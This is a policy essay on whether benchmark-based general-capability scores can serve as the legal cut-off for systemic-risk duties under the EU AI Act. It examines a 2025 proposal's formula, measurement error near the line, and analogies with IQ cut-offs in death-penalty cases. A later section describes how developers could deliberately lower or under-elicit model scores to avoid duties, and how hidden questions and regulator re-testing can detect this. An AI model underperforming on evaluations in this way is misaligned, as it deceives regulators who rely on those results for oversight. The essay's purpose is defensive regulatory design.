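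The ten benchmarks that Zhu tested for invariance also anchor the scale. Each had at least ten scores on each side of 1 July 2024 and still separated the later models. Zhu first estimated the anchors' difficulty and discrimination, then held those values fixed while estimating the other 54 benchmarks. This stops a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the whole scale, but any fault in the anchors affects all the other estimates. Developers themselves had reported 40% of the scores on the anchors, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks.

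Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six anchors that had worked differently across release years. The ranking of 496 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but the distances between models changed far more. The price index depends on those distances, which a rank correlation does not measure. With unadjusted capability estimates, the price of AI services at constant quality fell by 59% a year with all ten anchors and by 32% without the six. With the treatment of measurement error that Zhu had specified in advance, the declines were 40% and 29%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Zhu does not know which treatment is correct for these data.

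For a law, this favours comparing models with a reference model over using a rule based on distance, such as one that covers every model within five points of the best. Even with a correlation of 0.998, a typical model in a list of 496 could have moved about nine places in the order, which would matter a great deal among the top ten. The top models probably moved less than the rest, because they have scores on more benchmarks and Zhu's estimates for them are more precise.

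A regulator can design its anchors better than a researcher who depends on public scores. It can keep several secret, run them itself, and test the reference model on both the old and new benchmarks before retiring any. It should also recalculate the scale with each anchor left out in turn. If leaving out one anchor moves a model across the cut-off, the regulator should run more tests before it decides.

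## A threshold worked through: the 2025 proposal for the EU AI Act

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a cut-off of this kind in detail. It combines a model's benchmark scores into a first principal component and compares the result with that of a reference model. Under the proposal, a model that scores at least as high as the reference model has "high-impact capabilities". The formula and the scores of 33 models are public, so anyone can check how the rule would have worked.

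### The proposal's standing with the Commission

Hobbhahn and colleagues wrote the proposal for the Joint Research Centre, which released it in October 2025 with five other studies, including Burden and colleagues' framework for measuring breadth. The proposal represents the researchers' views and, according to a disclaimer, not necessarily the Commission's. Hobbhahn and colleagues also leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

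The Commission does not appear to have acted on the proposal. Its 2025 guidelines drew on the work of the same pool of experts, but they rely on training compute. Public debate has also been mostly about compute. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In February 2026, the Commission moved the systemic-risk criteria down its list of priorities, and LexisNexis noted that it was unclear whether the Commission had ruled them out for the year.

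There was little sign of change by late 2026. As of October, the Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing updated that month. The scientific panel that advises on enforcement met on 23 November to plan its first work on evaluations and on specific risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the European Commission's account of that meeting, does not mention a capability cut-off.

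### From scaling laws to a capability score

Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its size or training compute. Researchers usually find them by training a series of models of increasing size, which is expensive. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto instead used models that others had already released, and called the results observational scaling laws. They reduced the models' benchmark scores to a few principal components, then related those components to compute. This relation differed between model families, so two models trained with the same compute could have different capabilities.

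Hobbhahn and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer benchmarks to a compute threshold. Better training data can make a model more capable without adding any operations, and benchmark scores would reflect the improvement.

Their proposal uses only the first half of Ruan and colleagues' method. It extracts the first component, which they interpret as general capability, but the formula doesn't include compute. The relation between capability and compute therefore doesn't show that the cut-off is in the right place. Ruan and colleagues also needed three components to explain 97% of the variance, and the proposal uses only the first.

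Hobbhahn and colleagues also argue that the result should depend little on the choice of benchmarks, because rankings of machine-learning methods tend to carry over from one benchmark to another. They cite a study by Salaudeen and Hardt, which compares image-recognition models on two collections of images and so is indirect evidence about language models. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that mathematics tests alone would be insufficient.

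### Choosing the benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues set five conditions for a benchmark:

- It is widely accepted, which might mean more than 100 citations or regular use in developers' own comparisons.
- It measures a general capability, or adds one that the other benchmarks miss.
- It is not saturated. They count a benchmark as saturated when the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling.
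- Its questions are public, so that providers can test their own models.
- It is affordable. As a rough guide, a run should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days.

The first and third conditions can conflict, because older benchmarks have had more time both to collect citations and to become saturated. HumanEval, the set of short programming problems, had 5,561 citations by July 2025, compared with 823 for GPQA Diamond. But the researchers thought HumanEval might already be saturated by May of that year. A regulator that wants to tell the newest models apart should probably give the citation count little weight.

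The proposed basket contains six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options), GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and HumanEval are question-and-answer or programming tests. The other two test models as agents, using a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and a short version of MLE-bench, which sets machine-learning engineering tasks. The worked example uses only the first four, so it leaves out the agentic abilities that the researchers say the basket should cover.

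### The formula

The score is a weighted sum of a model's standardised results, where m and s are a benchmark's average and standard deviation and v is its weight in the first component:

score = Σ v(x − m) / s.

The regulator calculates m, s and v once from its table of models. A provider then only has to insert its model's scores, x, written as fractions of 1. With the numbers Hobbhahn and colleagues found, the provider multiplies each score by a coefficient, adds the four results and subtracts 5.25. The table gives the coefficients and the scores of GPT-4o, which they use as the reference model:

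| Benchmark | Coefficient | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 |
| MATH Level 5 | 2.30 | 0.476 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 |

GPT-4o's result is

2.60(0.735) + 3.27(0.439) + 2.30(0.476) + 1.98(0.902) − 5.25 ≈ 0.98.

Without rounding the coefficients, it is 0.99, and this is the cut-off.

Ten more percentage points on GPQA Diamond add 0.33 to a model's score, while ten more on HumanEval add 0.20. This is mainly because the models' GPQA scores were closer together, so the same gain is larger relative to the spread. When the scores are standardised, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights of 26%, 25%, 25% and 23%. The first component explains 69% of the variance and the second explains 18%.

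Since the weights are so similar, a plain average of the four percentages might work as well. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer something close to this as a simpler alternative. The nine models that match or exceed GPT-4o's average of 63.8% are the same nine that reach 0.99 on the formula. At least on these data, the plain average would be the better choice for a law. A provider could check it by hand, and the regulator would have to defend the weights openly instead of attributing them to a statistical procedure.

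### Tests that weak models can skip

To save weak models from the more expensive tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose three steps, with percentages that they call illustrative:

1. The provider runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65% does not have high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. The provider runs GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. Testing stops if the model scores below 40% and 45% respectively.
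3. The provider runs the remaining benchmarks and calculates the overall score.

On the published scores, 19 of the 33 models stop at the first step. It is unclear from the wording whether the second step excludes a model that falls short on just one test or only a model that falls short on both. If one is enough, 11 models reach the third step, and if it takes both, 13 do. The two readings differ only on Llama-3.1-405B, which misses only the GPQA mark, and Claude 3 Opus, which misses only the MATH mark. Under either reading, the steps don't exclude any model that reaches GPT-4o's overall score.

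The steps could in future exclude a model with a high overall score. Suppose a reasoning model with little factual knowledge scores 64% on MMLU-Pro, 60% on GPQA Diamond, 90% on MATH Level 5 and 95% on HumanEval. Its overall score would be 2.33, higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2.10, but its testing would stop at the first step. Hobbhahn and colleagues introduce the steps to reduce costs, but the steps also set minimum scores on three benchmarks. If the regulator only wants to save money, it should set these minimums low enough that a model stopped early could not have reached the cut-off even with perfect scores on the remaining tests.

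### Choosing the reference model

The choice of reference model largely determines how many models the rule covers. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice that illustrates the position in February 2025. By July, they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. Neither is in their table, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, has a score of 2.79. With that as the cut-off, two of the 33 models would qualify instead of nine.

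Kearns writes that Article 51 leaves the scope of "high impact capabilities" to technical experts. Hobbhahn and colleagues return the most important part of the question, the choice of reference model, to the regulator, which would decide on legal, policy and risk grounds. They suggest placing the cut-off between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest of the rest. To do this, the regulator must already have decided which models belong to the most advanced group, because the formula ranks models without showing where that group ends.

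As better models appear, the regulator would raise the cut-off, and some older models would no longer count as having high-impact capabilities. A provider's duties could therefore end even though its model is as dangerous as before.

### DeepSeek-R1 and other failed runs

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came 31st of the 33 models, with a score of −2.66. DeepSeek-V3, built on the same base model, came fifth with 1.83. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. They present their table as a proof of concept with known failures.

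In a real assessment, the error would have benefited the provider, which would have had little reason to look for it. R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so testing would have stopped at the first step. The provider would then have had no duty to assess and reduce systemic risks unless the model exceeded the compute threshold or the Commission designated it separately.

An evaluator who stopped early would also have missed the clearest warning sign. R1 scored 7.1% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would earn about 25%. A score that far below chance usually means that something went wrong with the test. The 49.9% on MMLU-Pro is less suspicious, because a weak model could plausibly score that.

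R1 was probably not the only failure. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 80.5% on HumanEval but less than 3% on each of the other three tests. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has an implausible score of 73.3% on MATH Level 5, slightly higher than o1-preview's. Both Llama 2 models also have a GPQA score of 39.3%, exactly the average of the other 31 models, so it seems to be a filled-in value.

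These errors affect the formula too. Five of the 33 models scored below chance on at least one multiple-choice test. Leaving them out raises the first component's share of the variance from 69% to about 77%. The weights also change, because the failed runs had exaggerated the spread of scores on some benchmarks. A percentage point on MMLU-Pro counts about 20% less than one on GPQA Diamond in the published formula, but about 7% more when the five models are excluded.

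Hobbhahn and colleagues specify the prompting style, randomness setting and number of runs for each question-and-answer test, but no token limit, even though R1 hit one. A legal procedure would need a limit high enough for reasoning models. It should also require providers to report how many questions went unanswered, and should treat a run as invalid if too many did.

### What the robustness tests measure

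Hobbhahn and colleagues describe their method as "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", although an annex calls the tests preliminary and says that a more rigorous analysis is needed. They removed benchmarks or models, or added random errors to the scores, then checked how far the ranking changed. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

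Tau (τ) is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With 33 models, there are 33 × 32 / 2 = 528 pairs, so 528 × (1 − τ) / 2 pairs change order.

Removing one benchmark gave a tau between 0.913 and 0.932, meaning that 18 to 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. Removing two gave a tau between 0.799 and 0.883, or 31 to 53 pairs. These shares are small, but no reasonable change of benchmarks would reverse most of the pairs, such as Llama 2 13B and o3-mini, and every such pair raises tau.

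A model's legal status depends only on whether it scores at least as high as GPT-4o. Only 32 of the 528 pairs include GPT-4o, and tau does not show how many of those changed order. Tau would be 0.913 if all 23 changes were among models well below the cut-off, and no model's status would change. It would also be 0.913 if GPT-4o fell 23 places and the other models kept their order, but then 23 models would newly qualify.

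The published scores make it possible to see what actually happens. Refitting the formula without each benchmark in turn reproduces the study's tau values, and it also shows which models move across the cut-off:

| Benchmark removed | Tau | Pairs that change order | Models that change status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.913 | 23 | GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large now qualify |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.928 | 19 | Gemini 1.5 Flash no longer qualifies |
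| MATH Level 5 | 0.920 | 21 | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B no longer qualify |
| HumanEval | 0.932 | 18 | Mistral Large now qualifies |

Four of the five models closest to GPT-4o change status depending on which benchmark the regulator drops. Most models are far enough from the cut-off to be unaffected, but the providers of those four could each argue that their duties depend on which tests the regulator happened to choose.

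Removing both MMLU-Pro and HumanEval gives the lowest tau, 0.799, and four models newly qualify: Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini, Amazon's Nova Pro and Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B qualifies only because its two remaining scores are the implausible 73.3% in mathematics and the filled-in 39.3% on GPQA Diamond. Even with a tau of 0.8, then, the legal threshold can cover a model that clearly should not qualify.

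The researchers also removed models at random before fitting the formula. With 20 of the 33 removed, tau still averaged 0.978. This is reassuring about the weights, which stay nearly equal whichever models remain. But a plain average would do even better on this test, since its weights don't depend on which models are included.

Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points to every score gave a tau of 0.913. This result also does not show how often errors would change a model's status. Mistral Large is 0.05 below the cut-off, and just over two more percentage points on MATH Level 5 would close that gap.

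### Saturated benchmarks and the six-month update

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, cut-off and test instructions every six months. Their example became outdated sooner. They describe its cut-off as an illustration for February 2025, but by July, three months before the study came out, they were suggesting stronger reference models.

HumanEval and MATH Level 5 are saturated for practical purposes by late 2026. OpenAI's o3-mini had already scored 97.0% and 95.2% on them in early 2025, and models have improved a lot since. MMLU-Pro, which the researchers thought might be almost saturated in 2025, is very likely saturated too. GPQA Diamond had more room, with a top score of 71.7% in the table, but it has probably also lost most of its power to separate the leading models. The example has no scores for the two agent benchmarks, so it can't be used to estimate how soon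 they would saturate.

Saturation also limits the formula. A model with perfect scores on all four tests would get

2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90.

Since o3-mini already scored 3.11, later models can improve on it by at most 1.8 points, of which HumanEval and MATH Level 5 together can contribute less than 0.2. A cut-off at GPT-4o's level would still identify models better than GPT-4o, but nearly every new model of any size would pass it. If the regulator used a current model as the reference, a few percentage points would separate that model from its rivals, and faulty questions would account for some of that difference.

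The one-point rule for retiring a benchmark is probably too strict to prevent this. The three best HumanEval scores in the table are 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so the benchmark would have been kept under the rule even though the researchers suspected it was saturated. If 3% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly scores about 97%, and the benchmark might never meet the rule. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases. A more direct test would be whether the leading models' scores differ by more than one model's scores vary between runs.

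The legal procedure may also be too slow for a six-month cycle. The European Commission can supplement the Act's benchmarks by delegated act, but if every change to the basket required one, the three months allowed for objections would take up half of each cycle. A delegated act could instead set out the method and the conditions for retiring a benchmark, and leave the current list to a document that the Commission can revise more quickly. The proposal does not address whether the Act allows this division.

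## Handling error near the cut-off and attempts to game it

In the 2025 example, Mistral Large scored 0.942 against a cut-off of 0.993, so it did not qualify as having high-impact capabilities. Four more correct answers out of 198 on GPQA Diamond would have put it over the cut-off. Before exempting a developer on such a small margin, a regulator should know how likely the result is to be wrong.

### The chance of a wrong classification

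Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). Mistral Large's 41.9% on GPQA Diamond therefore has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. The overall score adds four such shares, each multiplied by its coefficient w, so its standard error is

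SE = √Σ w²p(1 − p)/n.

*UnifiedPlayers* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, lists 12,032 questions for MMLU-Pro, 198 for GPQA Diamond and 164 for HumanEval. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* page lists 1,324 questions. With these counts, the standard error of Mistral Large's score is 0.13. GPQA Diamond contributes 77% of the variance because it has few questions and the largest coefficient, while MMLU-Pro contributes less than 1%.

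Mistral Large is thus only 0.39 standard errors below the cut-off. The chance that a model's true score lies on the other side is

P(wrong) = Φ(−|score − cut-off| / SE),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Four models are within two standard errors of the cut-off, not counting GPT-4o, which defines it:

| Model | Score | Standard errors from cut-off | Chance of wrong classification |
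|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.108 | 0.86 above | 20% |
| Mistral Large | 0.942 | 0.39 below | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.798 | 1.49 below | 7% |
| Nova Pro | 0.739 | 1.89 below | 3% |

The other 28 models are further from the cut-off. The chances of misclassification for all the models in the table add up to about 0.6, so on average this kind of error would misclassify fewer than one model.

These figures assume that the errors are normally distributed, that the coefficients are exact, that the test is the only evidence of a model's capability, and that the questions are independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for related questions tripled the standard error. Tripling it for MMLU-Pro would hardly change the total here, but tripling it for GPQA Diamond would change the total noticeably.

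The calculation also treats the cut-off as exact. That is correct if the law simply states the number 0.993. If the law instead covers any model at least as capable as GPT-4o, then GPT-4o's own standard error, also 0.13, matters too. With independent errors, the difference between the two models has a standard error of 0.18, and Gemini 1.5 Flash becomes a fifth model within two standard errors. But both models answered the same questions, and they probably found many of the same ones hard. Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which gives

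SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B,

where r is the correlation between the two models' results. If r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls back to 0.13. A regulator should therefore keep the reference model's result on every question, not only its totals.

Repeating the test reduces misclassification only modestly. The published GPQA Diamond and HumanEval scores match whole numbers of correct answers in a single run, such as 83 out of 198 for Mistral Large. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend averaging three runs for every question-and-answer benchmark except MMLU-Pro, where one is enough. In an example from Miller, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, K runs reduce the variance to (1 + 2/K)/3 of its original value. On that assumption, three runs would lower the standard error from 0.13 to about 0.10, and Mistral Large's chance of misclassification from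 35% to 30%. Even unlimited runs would leave that chance at about 25%, because repeating the same questions does not measure how the model would do on others.

A provider could reply that the law specifies these questions and no others. Enough runs would then show which side of the cut-off the model falls on, but the test would measure its performance on a particular list of questions rather than its capabilities, which are what the AI Act refers to.

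The formula also leaves out errors that don't come from sampling questions. Three of the four models in the table change status when the regulator drops one benchmark, and a broken run lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by far more than two standard errors. The percentages in the table are therefore probably too low.

### What to do with models near the line

The simplest rule is a hard line, under which a model's score alone determines whether the law's requirements apply. This is cheap and predictable, and neither side can argue about borderline cases. But if an error in the score puts a model on the wrong side of the line, either the developer pays for risk assessments and security that the law did not intend to require, or the public bears the risk of a model that nobody has checked.

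The regulator can shift this burden by moving the line. To catch 95% of models whose true score is exactly at the cut-off, it would lower the line by 1.645 standard errors, to 0.78. Eleven of the 33 models would then qualify instead of nine. If it instead wanted to be 95% confident before imposing duties, it would raise the line to 1.21, and seven would qualify, not including GPT-4o, even though it is the reference model.

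Another option is to require further tests for any model whose score falls in a band around the cut-off. A band of two standard errors would run from about 0.73 to 1.25 and contain the four models above and GPT-4o. For most developers this would work the same as a hard line, but those with models in the band, or the regulator, would pay for the extra tests. The money should go into new questions for the shortest benchmarks, since enlarging GPQA Diamond and HumanEval to 1,000 questions each would halve the standard error.

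Even then, Mistral Large's chance of misclassification would be about 21%, so a band still needs a final rule for models that remain inside it. It also needs a rule for whether the duties apply during the extra tests. Any delay burdens the developer if they do and the public if they don't, and in the second case the developer has little reason to hurry.

Under a rebuttable presumption, a developer whose model scores above the line must meet the duties unless it shows that the result is wrong. This makes sense when the developer has the better evidence, as it usually does about its own model. The presumption reduces the harm from scores that are too high, although a small company may find it cheaper to accept the duties than to contest them. It doesn't correct scores that are too low, because no developer will contest a result in its favour. The regulator therefore needs its own power to challenge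 low scores, such as the Commission's power to designate a model as posing systemic risk.

A presumption combined with a band seems the best of these options. Developers clearly above or below the cut-off would get a quick answer, and the regulator could focus on the few cases where more evidence might change the result.

### IQ cut-offs in death-penalty cases

American courts have faced a similar problem since 2002, when the Supreme Court held in *Atkins v. Virginia* that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability but left the states to decide who qualifies. Many states' definitions included an IQ cut-off of about 70, two standard deviations below the population average.

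Florida used an IQ score of 70 as a strict cut-off, and a prisoner who scored above it could not present any other evidence of disability. This rule barred Freddie Lee Hall, whose scores ranged from 71 to 80 after the sentencing court excluded two lower ones. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the strict cut-off was unconstitutional. The Court explained that a score of 71 represents a range of about 66 to 76 with 95% confidence. If that margin of error reaches the cut-off, the state must let the prisoner present other evidence, such as difficulty coping with everyday life.

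In effect, the ruling replaced a strict cut-off with a range of scores that triggers further inquiry. It did not exempt everyone in that range from execution. Some states had instead moved the strict cut-off to 75, and Hall did not challenge that approach. Moving the cut-off to 75 resembles lowering the AI cut-off to 0.78, since both give the benefit of the doubt to the side the rule is meant to protect.

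*Hall* left open what a court should do with several scores near the cut-off. Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had five IQ scores: 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The lower courts found that he was intellectually disabled, and Alabama appealed. In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court was expected to settle how to combine such scores, but on 21 May it dismissed the case without ruling on the question. The dismissal left the lower courts' decision in place and effectively spared Smith from execution, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Supreme Court decision on death row IQ case will spare prisoner's life* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), updated the same day, lists the question as unresolved.

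The justices' separate opinions are still useful to a regulator with several results for one model. Justice Alito, joined on this point by three others, argued that courts could calculate a composite score, take the median or ask an expert where the scores cluster. A composite usually has a smaller error than any single test. Smith's five scores average 74.6. If their errors are independent and each score has a standard error of 3, the average has a standard error of 3/√5, or about 1.3. Its 95% range is then about 72 to 77, entirely above 70.

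But the errors may not be independent. The *Hall* opinion warned that repeated tests can share a flaw and so give similar wrong answers. If half of the error variance in Smith's scores were common to all five tests, the standard error of the average would be 2.3, and the range would reach down to 70. Benchmarks have the same weakness, since a model that runs out of tokens on one test may well do so on the next.

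Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, defended weighing the scores alongside all the other evidence. She noted that none of the experts in the case had used a formula to combine the scores, and that the parties agreed no single method was mandatory. Alito replied that without clear rules such cases become "battles of experts". A regulator would face the same criticism if it relied on judgement for every borderline model, especially as large developers can afford many experts.

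The justices also disagreed about the standard of proof. Alabama requires a prisoner to prove disability by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. Alito objected that the lower courts had found only that Smith's IQ "could be" 70 or less. If an AI model's score is the only evidence, a more-likely-than-not standard gives the same result as a hard cut-off, because the chance that the model is truly above the cut-off passes 50% when its score reaches the cut-off. Legislators who want to miss fewer models have to choose a lower probability. A rule covering every model with at least a 30% chance of exceeding the cut-off would include Mistral Large.

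The rule for combining several scores also matters. Suppose a model's true score is one standard error above the line, and it takes five independent tests. Each test has a 16% chance of putting the model below the line, but the chance that at least one will is 58%. Taking the lowest score would therefore exempt the model more often than not. The appeals court in Smith's case seemed to use a rule like this at first, relying on the lower end of the range for the lowest score, until the Supreme Court sent the case back in 2024. A regulator should fix the number of tests in advance and average the scores.

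The comparison with AI has limits:

- An IQ score compares a person with a population that changes slowly, while the leading AI models can change within months.
- Practice on earlier tests can raise a person's later scores. A regulator can restart a model from the same state for each run, so repeated tests are both cheaper and more informative.
- Publishers of IQ tests report a standard error for each test. For AI, the question-sampling error is easy to calculate, but errors from prompts, tools and the choice of benchmarks may be larger.
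- An execution is irreversible, so a court has strong grounds to avoid errors in one direction. An AI developer that wrongly receives extra duties can appeal and have them removed, while harm from an unchecked model may fall on people who had no part in the case.

Alito also argued that an IQ score is more likely to be too low than too high, because anxiety, poor sleep and deliberate failure all lower it. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities disputed this for scores grouped near the boundary. The argument is weaker still for AI, because leaked answers raise a model's score, even though failed runs and weak prompts lower it.

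### Why a developer might want a low score

Companies normally compete for high benchmark scores, but a legal duty triggered by a high score also gives them a reason to score low on the tests that determine whether the duty applies. Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish between making a model worse on the relevant benchmarks and testing a capable model in a way that does not draw out its full performance. These need different remedies because only the first changes the model.

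A developer might also stay just under the cut-off by building a model that really is less capable. This is not cheating, and if the cut-off is in the right place, the public gets a less dangerous model, which is part of the law's purpose. It is a problem when the model is weaker only in what the benchmarks measure and keeps its more dangerous abilities.

Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage companies from deliberately scoring low, because customers use the same benchmarks to choose a model. That is plausible for a large drop, but near the cut-off a handful of questions can determine whether a company has extra duties, and few customers would notice the difference. Reputation also gives little protection if a company advertises one set of results and submits another to the regulator.

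The IQ cases suggest a partial remedy. A prisoner facing execution has an obvious reason to score low, and a Texas court used this to discount the lower end of a prisoner's range. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Moore v. Texas* (2017), holding that such considerations cannot narrow a test's margin of error. But two of Smith's scores came from school records made long before he had that motive. The closest equivalent for AI is the results a developer produces for customers, investors or its own engineers. A regulator could require the developer to hand over all of these results and ask it to explain any that are clearly better than its official submission.

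### How well the remedies work

Prescribed settings are the easiest remedy to introduce. For question-and-answer tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 1. This agrees with Miller's advice not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the model's behaviour and can make the estimate less precise.

But a list of settings prevents only the problems its writers thought of, and theirs omits a token limit. They specify only a few basic tools for agents, and accept that weak testing would be easier to arrange there. This is a significant gap because the basket is meant to include two agent benchmarks.

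The regulator can also repeat the tests itself. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator's result replace the provider's if the regulator gets "substantially better performance" with the methods the provider says it used. A legal rule would have to define "substantially". Under Miller's assumptions about difficulty, two single runs of GPQA Diamond can easily differ by 8 percentage points by chance, or by just under 5 with three runs on each side.

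Even a larger gap does not prove bad faith. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's GPQA results for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by ten points, and neither organisation had an evident reason to understate the score. Ten points on that one benchmark correspond to 0.33 on the proposal's scale, or about two and a half standard errors. The regulator should therefore be able to replace a low result without proving that it was intentional. It should also be free to use better methods than the provider did, because otherwise a provider with poor methods would keep its low score.

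Re-running tests is probably the most useful remedy, because it corrects both deliberate and accidental failures. It requires access to the model, which the Commission has been able to demand since August 2026. It also takes staff and computing time, so the regulator might repeat every test for models in the band and for a random sample of other models. Developers gain less from scoring slightly below the cut-off if they know that such a score will lead to a second test.

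Private questions make it harder for a developer to artificially raise or lower a model's test score. Hobbhahn and colleagues would allow the regulator to add hidden benchmarks to the public ones. A model that does much better on the public questions may have been trained on the answers, and one that does much worse on them deserves a closer look. This comparison requires large question sets. With 198 questions in each set and scores near 50%, a difference of up to 10 points could be due to chance. With 1,000 in each, the margin is about 4.5 points.

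Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page describes a set of 350 very hard math problems, of which only 12 were public. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* results for several leading models, OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in its hardest tier, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of those 20 and three of the 28, so there was no sign that access had helped, though eight solved problems are too few to rule it out. A regulator would do well to copy this design, withholding some problems from the developer and comparing results on the two groups. It should count a question as private only if no provider has had access to it, and should replace questions once it has sent them to a model on a provider's own servers.

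Hobbhahn and colleagues would also forbid providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and would rely on statistical analysis or whistleblowers to detect violations. They give no evidence about how often either would succeed. Land and Bikel's analysis of faulty questions shows the limits of statistical detection. They flagged one model but could not explain its answers, and they flagged it because it matched the test unusually well, not because it appeared to fail deliberately.

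An employee could reveal what the developer intended, which cannot be determined from the statistics. But this depends on someone knowing about the intent, being willing to report it and having protection. The regulator should make reporting easy, but should not treat an absence of reports as evidence that a result is sound.

### A fixed cut-off or one that moves with the frontier

A fixed cut-off gives developers the most certainty. A company can estimate before training whether its model will exceed the cut-off, and competitors' releases will not change where the cut-off is. But as models improve, more of them will exceed it, including many far behind the leading models.

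A moving cut-off fits the AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models, and it keeps the number of covered models manageable. Hobbhahn and colleagues would update it every six months, which is less time than some developers need to plan, train and test a model, so a company could start work without knowing which cut-off will apply at release. A company whose model is slightly above the current cut-off also has a reason to delay release until the next update.

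Burden and colleagues, writing for the same Commission research service about the definition of a general-purpose model, aimed for a method that would remain relevant for about two years. The difference is reasonable, because a cut-off for competence across a wide range of tasks can stay in place longer than a cut-off for being among the most advanced models, which is defined by comparison with other models.

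Each update is also an opportunity to reduce errors. If the gap between the most advanced models and the rest is wide, few models will be near the proposal's cut-off between them. In the published table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.78 and the next model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scores 1.34. With a cut-off halfway between them, at 1.56, six models would qualify and none would have more than about a 5% chance of misclassification. The expected number of errors would fall from 0.6 to about 0.1.

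The drawback of placing the line in a gap between scores is that the regulator would choose it after seeing the scores, knowing which companies it would include. A company just above the gap could reasonably suspect that the regulator had drawn the line to catch it. To reduce this suspicion, the regulator could publish, before it collects the scores, the rule it will use to find a gap. New models may also fill the gap before the next update.

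A workable compromise would be to fix the cut-off for a year at a time and announce each new one several months before it takes effect. The regulator would judge a model by the cut-off in force on its release date, so that developers could plan for it. When the cut-off rises, the duties attached to older models should not end automatically. Developers could apply to have them lifted, and the regulator would first have to check that the model no longer poses the risks that led to the duties.

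## Whether a generality measure should trigger legal duties

A carefully placed cut-off helps only if a capability score is the right basis for legal duties. The law could instead rely on training compute, a capability profile, tests of specific dangerous capabilities, or reach (the number of people who use a model). A regulator would want a measure that is available before release, cheap, hard to game, closely tied to harm and usable for years. The table gives a rough rating of each option.

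| Measure | Available before release | Cheap | Hard to game | Tied to harm | Durable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, even before training | Yes | Mostly | Loosely | No, because methods improve |
| General-factor score | Yes, after training | Fairly | Partly | Loosely | Only with new benchmarks |
| Capability profile | Yes, after training | Less so | Partly | Better, if it covers the dangerous fields | Only with new benchmarks |
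| Danger-specific tests | Yes, after training | No | Partly | Closely | Only with new tests |
| Reach | No | Yes | Mostly, for hosted models | For harms that grow with use | Yes |

### Training compute

A company decides how much compute to use before it starts training, so with a compute threshold, unlike a benchmark, it can tell whether the rule will apply while it can still change its plans. Caputo (2025) adds in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments can track. Only a few rich companies can afford such runs, so a compute threshold applies to those best able to bear the burden. Scaling laws also let a regulator predict roughly how capable a model will be before it is trained.

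Caputo's main argument, however, is that the link between training compute and capability is weakening, partly because reasoning at inference time can make a finished model much better at hard problems without increasing its training compute. The AI Act counts "computation used for training", and Caputo thinks regulators would have to interpret those words very broadly to cover reasoning.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers, weakens the link further. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to reason outscored GPT-4o in Burden and colleagues' assessment. Leading models train on around 15 trillion tokens, according to Caputo. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 14-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eighth of the Act's threshold. Recital 111 also counts the compute used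 to generate synthetic training data, but this is usually far less than the compute used to train the stronger model.

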